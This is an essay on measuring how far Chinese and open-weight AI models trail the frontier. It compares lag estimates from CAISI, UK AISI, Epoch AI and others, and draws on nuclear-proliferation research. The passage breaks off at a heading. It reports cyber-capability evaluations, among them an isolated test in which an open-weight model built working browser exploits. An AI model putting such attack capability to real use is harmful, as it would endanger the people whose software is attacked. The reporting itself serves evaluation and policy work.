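# Who reaches frontier AI first, and what decides how fast others follow

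## Frontier AI and the competing explanations of who gets it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write software, read contracts, work through a physics problem and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. The definition includes a date because newer models overtake older ones. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

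A few developers (companies or institutes that train AI models), nearly all American, reach each new level of capability first, and others follow within months. A follower's lag is the time between the first developer reaching a level and that follower reaching it. People who study AI disagree about what determines the order and the lag, and much policy depends on the answer. A government can hold a follower back by withholding chips if chips are the deciding factor, but this may achieve very little if the deciding factor is a handful of unusual researchers.

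### What goes into a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that computers adjust in small steps until the model performs well on its training material. Developers do this in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the internet. In post-training, it works on narrower material and practice tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

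Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 calculations in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. That is about three hundred times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Specialised chips in large data centres train the models, and the same kinds of chip then run them for users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that new computing capacity for AI doubles every nine months. The United States has received 72% of the world's supply since 2022, and China about 10%.

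Chips need electricity, and China generates about twice as much of it as the United States. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that power. Cheap power also only helps a developer run less efficient chips, and does not replace the advanced chips the developer lacks.

Pre-training and post-training use different kinds of data. For pre-training, American and Chinese developers draw on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, by Qian's figures. Post-training needs specialised tasks and examples, which developers write themselves or buy. Post-training data has become much more important. Qian cites an industry estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will grow from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026,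 while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to design and train a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, shows how much they can improve a model. Moonshot kept K3 as the base, put it through a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and replaced some of its internal layers with a type that handles long documents more efficiently. On a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, the margin over the average model rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

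Skilled people devise these methods and keep very large training runs from failing. Developers differ widely in how many they employ. At the end of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, by Qian's count. Money pays for the people, the chips, the power and the bought data. Masoud (2026) estimates in *Diffuse and Democratize* that training costs for leading models grow by a factor of two to three each year, a pace only a small number of firms and states can match.

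### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them once they are public. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers can only send it requests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a typical closed release, with access going first to a limited set of organisations, then to ChatGPT subscribers and to other companies' software through OpenAI's own interface and Amazon's cloud service. A developer that keeps the weights can also choose its customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, only to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

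Hardware requirements and licence terms can limit who runs the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed copy takes 1.4, so running it on a home computer is unrealistic, according to IT之家. Under the licence, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

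A closed model can also become open-weight. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was in practice closed for twelve days. Companies outside China release open-weight models too. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

### Inventing, matching and using a capability

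News reports often conflate three events that can happen months or years apart. A developer invents a capability when it trains the first model anywhere that has it. Another developer matches the capability when it trains its own model that has it. People use the capability when they apply it to a task, whoever trained the model.

A case from computer security shows all three. Software makers publish security fixes before they reach every user, and an attacker who studies a fix can work out the flaw behind it. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to frontier models with advanced hacking skills. In autumn 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a test environment cut off from the internet. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks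 on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. The developers of closed frontier models had invented the capability, and Z.ai had matched a good part of it. Use would mean criminals attacking real people with GLM 5.3, and the isolated test is no evidence that this had happened. Epoch AI expects such attacks to increase.

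Followers can match a capability by finding the method independently, reading about it in published research, or hiring someone who knows it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Downloading someone else's weights, by contrast, lets an organization use a model's capabilities without learning how to train the next model, as when a bank installs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines.

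Customers adopt frontier models at a different pace from the one at which developers release them. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI tracked its business customers from April to November 2026 and found that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active user, against 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Departments tended to shift towards frontier models faster when the newer model was better at their kind of work, but the correlation was weak (0.34 across 19 departments). Users also do not always choose the leading developer. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some months after an American closed model had reached the same level, and the Chinese share of the world market for such models then rose from about 3% to about 13%, according to figures Masoud cites from the research organisation RAND.

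Writers use "diffusion" to mean both the use of a technology and the spread of a capability from the first developer or state that has it to others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose argument Masoud sets out, means use. Electricity changed American productivity decades after the invention of the dynamo, once factories had reorganised around it, and Ding expects AI to follow a similar course. When the question is who reaches the frontier, diffusion has the narrower meaning of a capability spreading to others.

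### Developers and states

Developers train the models, but headlines usually credit countries. The headline of ABC News's September story was about China closing the technology gap with the United States, though the models in the story came from four competing companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares companies with governments in a passage that Qian quotes, on "the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

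This distinction affects how to read Epoch AI's figure of 72%, which counts chips by the country where they end up. A developer in that country may be able to use many of them or none. The main power in this field that states have and developers lack is export controls, rules that bar or license the sale of goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The United States and its partners use them to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. But a government does not automatically possess what a company on its territory has built, so a company's lead becomes a state's lead only under particular conditions.

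### The field in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in frontier AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single Intelligence Index. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the same firm, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61. Google's place is recent. Until late September it had gone more than seven months without a new closed model above its lighter "Flash" class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The other top American developers are Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Tencent and Xiaomi also appear in the rankings. Moonshot's Kimi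 K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, and Raschka estimates that it is about three months behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model. The order among the leaders depends on the measure. When users voted between anonymous answers in the last week of November, Google took the top three places, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Its third-placed model tied on points with Meta's, and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth.

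### Three explanations and the race narrative

Three competing explanations for this order come from research on how nuclear weapons spread. According to the technology explanation, whoever acquires the inputs and know-how gets the capability, in the same order. Its proponents forecast by counting chips, money and researchers, and by tracking how methods spread between developers.

According to the political and military explanation, security threats, alliances, prestige and government decisions determine who gets frontier AI. Chips and researchers still matter, but a determined government can assemble them or deny them to a rival. A forecaster who accepts this explanation therefore looks first at which states feel threatened and which can rely on an ally.

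The case-specific explanation is that each arrival at the frontier depends on particular people, bets and accidents that no general factor captures. For example, a founder might back a research direction early, or a company might lose a year to a disappointing model. Someone who holds this view would look at each developer's history and distrust forecasts based on national totals.

In the race narrative, states, above all the United States and China, compete to reach a decisive AI capability first. Masoud compares the way people tell it to the story of the space race. People in Washington also use it to argue about speed. Several told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, and so make it more comfortable with slowing down.

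To explain why some developers lag behind others, we first need to measure who reached each capability and when. We then need predictions specific enough to fail, because a vague version of any of the three explanations will fit every arrival after the fact. With those predictions, we can test each explanation against the record, starting with technology, then politics and military need, then the histories of individual developers. Whatever survives should be good enough to forecast who will reach the next capability and when. The race narrative comes last because checking it requires all of that evidence and an answer to whether a company's lead belongs to its government.

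## Measuring who arrived first and how far behind the others are

A lag is the time between two dates, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them. Measuring it requires picking a capability, setting a threshold for having it, and deciding which event counts as arrival. The lag is then the time from the arrival of the first model that passed the threshold to the follower's arrival. Testers who made these choices differently have placed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from two to eight months behind the frontier.

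### Choosing a capability, a threshold and an arrival event

The capability can be as narrow as breaking into a computer network, or as broad as an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). An index makes developers easy to rank, but it averages over very uneven abilities. In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

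The threshold for counting a capability as reached matters most when a model succeeds only some of the time. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. K3 therefore had the capability in July if one success is enough, but not if the threshold is half of all attempts.

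Several events can count as arrival. The first is the announcement, which is the weakest evidence because nobody outside the developer can check it. The second is hosted access, when customers can send requests to the model on the developer's computers and outsiders can start testing it. Even this date can be unclear, as with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra. The third is the publication of the weights.

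The fourth event, actual use, has no single date, and the evidence for it is mostly traffic data. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) cites a Mozilla count in which eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight and seven were Chinese. The count is good evidence of heavy use by customers of one marketplace, but it can't show when that use began.

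The right event to date depends on the question. To compare two developers' skill, it makes sense to use the date each one offered hosted access. A security agency worried about misuse without safeguards needs the date the weights were released, and an economist needs the date the model came into use.

### Looking back from the follower to the leader

Raschka applies the look-back method to open-weight models. For each model, he takes the date its weights became public and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. His scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to put models released years apart on one scale.

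Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at arrival was 64 days. That figure compares the date of hosted access for the leader with the date of published weights for the follower. Moonshot had opened hosted access on 23 October, so the lag is 52 days when measured by hosted access for both models.

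By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, although neither model had changed. He was now counting to the present rather than to the day the weights came out, 29 days earlier. Counted this way, the figure measures how long ago a model first reached the level of the best one that anyone can download. It rises by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

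The difference can be large. Suppose a follower releases a model every 100 days, and each is 64 days behind the leader on release day. The time since the leader first reached the follower's level then grows from 64 days to 164 before each new release, and averages 114. The 64-day figure is the right one for forecasting the next arrival, while the 114-day average shows how outdated the best downloadable model usually is.

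By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from 2024, was 71 days behind. The frontier moves in jumps, so a small difference in score can add months to a model's lag if it spans one of them. Ergo's score of 323 is only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but its lag is 111 days longer because it is measured from Claude Fable 5 in June, while K3.1 Pro's is measured from Fable 5.1 in September.

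Scores are also uncertain, which makes the lag uncertain. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 at its release on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level seven and a half months earlier. But the table also gives low and high values of about 141 and 147, which may be the bounds of a 95% interval. The lag would be ten months at the low value, which matches OpenAI's o3-mini, and less than five months at the high value, which matches xAI's Grok 4.

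Lags among the American leaders are often shorter than this error. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year, but after it lost the lead in February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. It is therefore usually safe to say that an American developer reached a level first, but much harder to say which one.

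### How the published estimates were made

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates the gap only for computer attacks. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

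The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them.

CAISI covers more fields. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

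p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together so that the probabilities match the observed successes and failures as closely as possible. It then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5, which is 460 points higher, should succeed about 93% of the time.

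CAISI converted points into months by finding an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method with a slightly different set of tests. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In computer security it matched Claude Opus 4.6, as it did on UK AISI's short tasks.

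Epoch AI has published several estimates, which measure different gaps. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models of any nationality, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) found four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in narrower fields, with six to seven months in computer security (from October 2026) and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (from September).

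Epoch AI also expresses the four-month lag it found as 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so the same 8 points can correspond to four months or eight. The frontier moves in jumps, so points don't convert into time at a fixed rate.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on data up to 1 September 2026. It used measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to closed models and another to open-weight ones, Tom's Hardware reports. Open-weight models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models did.

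In Mozilla's fit, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The two trends converge, so the lag between them depends on where one measures it. The trends also depend on which models METR tested. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model long after release or skip it entirely.

### Why the estimates disagree

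Several testers measured the same two Chinese models, so the tests can be compared with the model held fixed. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports the lowest figures, which come from applying the look-back method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index before its latest overhaul.

| Tester and test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, as CAISI read them | about 2 months | not applicable |
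| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short security tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, computer security | no estimate in months | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | 8 months | 6 months |

CAISI's individual scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how the choice of tests produces such a spread. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On three public sets of competition mathematics, it scored 96% or 97%, slightly above Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate programs into another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. An index will therefore show a much shorter lag if it consists mostly of tests like GPQA-Diamond than if it consists of tests like PortBench.

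One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. Another is that the public tests have become so easy that nearly every model scores above 90%, which makes it hard to tell good models from better ones. CAISI's scores are consistent with both explanations, and either would make lag estimates based on public tests too short.

Other evidence suggests that open-weight models lag further behind on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts them 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it moved 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new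 one. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so tuning to public questions may explain only part of the wider gap.

Test settings also affect scores. Many models let the user choose how much effort they spend on a task. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That gain is nearly twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

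The testers' interests also warrant some suspicion. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and points out that the gap CAISI measures widens over time, while the gap Artificial Analysis measures stays roughly constant. On the other side, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy. But CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and the private tests by people with no stake in American policy also show a longer lag. I would give CAISI's estimate of eight months more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

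All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. According to Globaia, a site that charts METR's data, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models while it worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Followers hold models back too, since Moonshot must have finished Kimi K3.1 Pro before launching it. The public lag therefore understates the real lag only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

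Users of open weights experience a different lag, which depends partly on their hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running them lists 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla also scored the open-weight models that fit on smaller machines. The best one for a single server was 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index at the time, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag for models that run on consumer graphics cards was up to a year.

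*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this delay in a model of who gets a capability and when. In the model, a user has effective access when they obtain a substitute some other way or when they get the released weights running, whichever comes first. A well-funded company may need days to get the weights running, while a small hospital may never manage it with the largest models.

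### The same two models on two indices

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears much closer to Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index than on its Intelligence Index. On the Progress Index, Kimi scores 337 against Fable's 368, a gap of 8%. On the Intelligence Index, it scores about 47 against Fable's 65, a gap of about 18 points, or 28%. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the Intelligence Index gap at 11 to 12 points, but that matches late October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

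Neither percentage measures a lead. The Progress Index, like CAISI's scale, uses item response theory, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave the differences in ability unchanged but shrink Kimi's percentage deficit to about 2%. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on nine tests, so the gap between the models depends on how hard the tests are. If both models scored above 90% because the tests were easy, the gap would almost disappear.

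A look-back would convert gaps on both indices into days, but it needs scores for older models. The Progress Index has them back to November 2022. The current Intelligence Index has far fewer. Of the 110 models in a gallery Raschka (2026) maintains, only 15 had a score on it in early November. Both indices also leave out a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as primarily a test of English text, so it would not show a Chinese developer's lead on Chinese-language tasks.

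### Signs of a bad estimate

Several mistakes recur in published claims about who is ahead:

- The claim relies on launch-day results in one field. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's launch and drew on its first place in a test of website coding by the evaluator Arena. Raschka's look-back later put K3 95 days behind.
- The developer picked the tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In the joint British and American tests, K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.
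- The gap is a percentage with no dates. In July 2026 Mozilla announced that open models were within 3% of the best closed ones, which could mean a week or half a year.
- The scores come from different versions of an index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, on an older version. Subtracting Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 yields a plausible gap of 18 points that means nothing.
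- The writer confuses the age of a level with the time taken to reach it. EconoTimes wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the American level within 93 days, when it had taken 64.
- "Open-weight" stands in for "Chinese". Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a closed model.

### The Chinese lag in December 2026

The best estimate of the Chinese lag in general capability is three to seven months, measured from the first American release at a given level to the first Chinese one. Kimi K3's lag of 95 days is a safer lower end than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, which comes from one model on one index. Kimi K3.1 Pro also does much worse on the Intelligence Index's private tests.

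Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models up to the end of 2025 is seven months, which is also the top of both UK AISI's range and Epoch AI's latest estimate for computer security. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly higher, but that model dates from April, and CAISI found a shorter lag of six months for GLM-5.2 in June. A reasonable single estimate is about five months for general capability and six or seven for computer security. Evaluating Kimi K3.1 Pro on CAISI's private tests would narrow the range more than another public leaderboard could.

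## What each explanation predicts, and how nuclear research tested them

Measuring a lag does not explain why it occurred. Political scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The United States built the bomb in 1945, other states followed over the next six decades, and many that seemed able to build one never did. Researchers have tested explanations based on technology, politics and the particulars of each case against that record.

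### Kennedy's forecast

In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy warned that the United States could face 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation* (Ogilvie-White, 1996) links this forecast to technological determinism, the belief that every country will build nuclear weapons as soon as it has the technical ability. By the end of the 1970s, seven or eight states had built a nuclear device.

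The failed forecast doesn't refute the technology explanation on its own. States agreed a Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and suppliers tightened their export rules, so perhaps many countries couldn't get what they needed. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) describes a 1977 study by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues that makes it possible to check this. They sorted states without nuclear weapons by how long each would need to build one. Nine had full access to fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium used in a bomb) and needed about a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Fifteen others had a reactor and needed four years. The rest needed at least six.

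Of the nine states that were a year away from a bomb, only South Africa built one. A lack of technology can't explain why the other eight didn't, because they already had the hardest part. Ranking states by the time they needed was better at predicting the order in which they got the bomb. South Africa came from the one-year group, Pakistan from the four-year group and North Korea from the slowest, and they got the bomb in that order. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that technology affects how fast a state finishes more than whether it starts.

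### Meyer's test

Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, asked whether a nation that acquires the technical ability to make nuclear weapons must eventually make them. To answer, he needed to know which states could build the bomb, which had decided to, and what might have motivated them.

He called the unused ability to build a bomb "latent capacity" and measured it with ten technical and economic indicators, such as uranium deposits, steel production, nitric acid production and electricity supply. He couldn't count skilled people directly, so he took three years of running a research reactor as a sign that a country had nuclear engineers. He took a car industry, or car assembly combined with the manufacture of radios and televisions, as a sign that it had specialists in explosives and electronics. By these measures, 34 states could have built the bomb in 1982.

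Meyer wrote that "nuclear weapons do not generate spontaneously from stockpiles of fissile material". A government with the latent capacity to build them also had to decide to do so, and Meyer coded the cases in which one did. O'Neil and Stout, in *Motivations of Proliferation*, put the total at thirteen but name twelve: the wartime programmes of Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union; the later programmes of Britain, France and China; and those of India, Israel, South Africa and South Korea.

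To explain these decisions, Meyer drew 11 incentives and six disincentives from 11 earlier works. He then wrote rules for deciding when each was present.

| Group | Conditions | One of Meyer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Power and prestige | Regional ambitions; global ambitions; isolation from neighbours; a wish for more status in an alliance | Alliance status: the state has a formal defence pact with a nuclear power |
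| Military threat | A nuclear-armed adversary; an adversary with latent capacity; an overwhelming conventional threat | Conventional threat: calculated from military spending and the size of armed forces |
| Domestic politics | Unrest; a recent military defeat; nuclear weapons in the region; an intolerable defence burden | Unrest: at least 12 strikes, riots and protests in a year, and at least twice the previous year's number |
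| Disincentives | A nuclear ally; treaty commitments; a peaceful reputation; a rival with latent capacity; the risk of a pre-emptive attack; the risk that someone seizes the weapons | Seizure: three coups or revolutions in the past ten years, with recent ones counting most |

Earlier writers had disagreed about the effect of a nuclear ally. Some thought a state might build the bomb to gain status in the alliance, while others thought the ally's protection made a bomb unnecessary. In Meyer's tests, having a nuclear ally discouraged programmes more strongly than any other disincentive. But Britain and France built their own weapons despite their alliance with the United States.

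If a technological imperative existed, most states with latent capacity would have started a weapons programme, but most did not. Meyer concluded that political and military factors explained past decisions to acquire or forgo the bomb.

Meyer did much less to test the view that every case is unique. His book has a chapter on the technological imperative and another on motives, but none on uniqueness. His model tests that view only indirectly, because conditions coded the same way for every country should not explain the decisions if the cases have nothing in common. But with 17 conditions and about a dozen decisions to start a programme, some would fit by chance. One condition, a peaceful reputation, applied only to Sweden, Switzerland and India, so using it comes close to explaining those countries one at a time. His result therefore counts heavily against the technology explanation and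 only slightly against the case-specific one. Mitchell Reiss, whose 1988 book *Without the Bomb* Ogilvie-White discusses, still thought it unwise to generalise, because motives differed so much between states.

### Were the capable states really capable?

Meyer's conclusion depends on his list of capable states, and Sagan has shown that such lists can be badly wrong. When the political scientist Richard Stoll updated Meyer's data, he assumed that any state could buy uranium and counted 48 capable states in 1992. North Korea was not among them, although it had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from a reactor between 1989 and 1991. A later version of the indicators, by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, ranked North Korea below Trinidad and Tobago in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a nuclear device.

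The indicators went wrong because they measured the breadth of a country's industry instead of its access to fissile material. If many of the 34 states in Meyer's argument could not have built a bomb, their restraint needs no political explanation.

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta) uses a stricter definition, under which a state has latent capacity only if it can run a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium. By this definition, 32 states have had latent capacity at some time, and only ten states have obtained nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reached a similar conclusion about civilian nuclear power, which raises a state's technical capacity but seldom leads to a bomb. So Meyer's main finding holds up with a better measure.

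### Starting a programme and finishing it

Technology still matters, though. Jo and Gartzke's 2007 statistical study analysed the start of a nuclear weapons programme separately from the possession of a weapon. They dated the American programme from 1942, when President Roosevelt authorised it, and suspected programmes from the year nuclear activity noticeably increased. Security threats and technological capability both helped predict which states started programmes. Security threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped predict which states possessed weapons. Mattiacci and Jones found that latent capacity makes a state more likely both to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them.

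Jo and Gartzke also tried to measure the spread of nuclear knowledge, using the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. Sagan objects that this measures only the passage of time. Similarly, a shrinking AI lag would not prove that know-how was spreading without evidence of how it reached the followers.

The distinction between starting and finishing splits a lag in two:

lag = delay before the follower starts + time the follower then needs

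The Soviet Union began a full-scale effort in 1945 and had a bomb four years later, so nearly all of its lag behind the United States was building time. China started in 1955 and tested a bomb in 1964, so its 19-year lag was ten years of delay before starting and nine years of building. North Korea started in 1980 and first tested a bomb successfully in 2009, after 35 years of delay and 29 years of building. Threats and alliances mainly explain the delay, while technology should matter most for the building time.

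Successful nuclear weapons programmes that began later took longer, which contradicts the simplest version of the technology explanation. It predicts that they would be faster, because knowledge spreads and equipment improves. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 serious attempts to build the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, and Iran's outcome was uncertain when he wrote. North Korea's 29 years raise that average considerably, but the other two successes still averaged about 11 years.

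Hymans blames management in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that the early projects succeeded because scientists and engineers controlled their own work. Many later projects belonged to states where a ruler could easily overrule the experts and reward loyalty over competence. China in the 1950s and 1960s was poor and politically chaotic, but the general in charge of its bomb project, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists, and they finished three years ahead of the original target. On the original schedule, they would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which sent many of the country's nuclear experts to work on farms.

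He also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain the slowdown, because its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and programmes had slowed well before then. A lack of money can't explain it either, since Iraq spent about $1 billion in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium, and the states that failed had higher average incomes per person than those that succeeded.

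However, income per person is a poor measure of engineering skill, especially in states that depend on oil revenue. Most early programmes were in industrial countries with strong scientific institutions, so programmes may have slowed partly because the most capable states went first. With 17 cases, it is hard to distinguish Hymans' management argument from a broader version of the technology explanation that counts organisation as an input.

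### Explanations fitted after the fact

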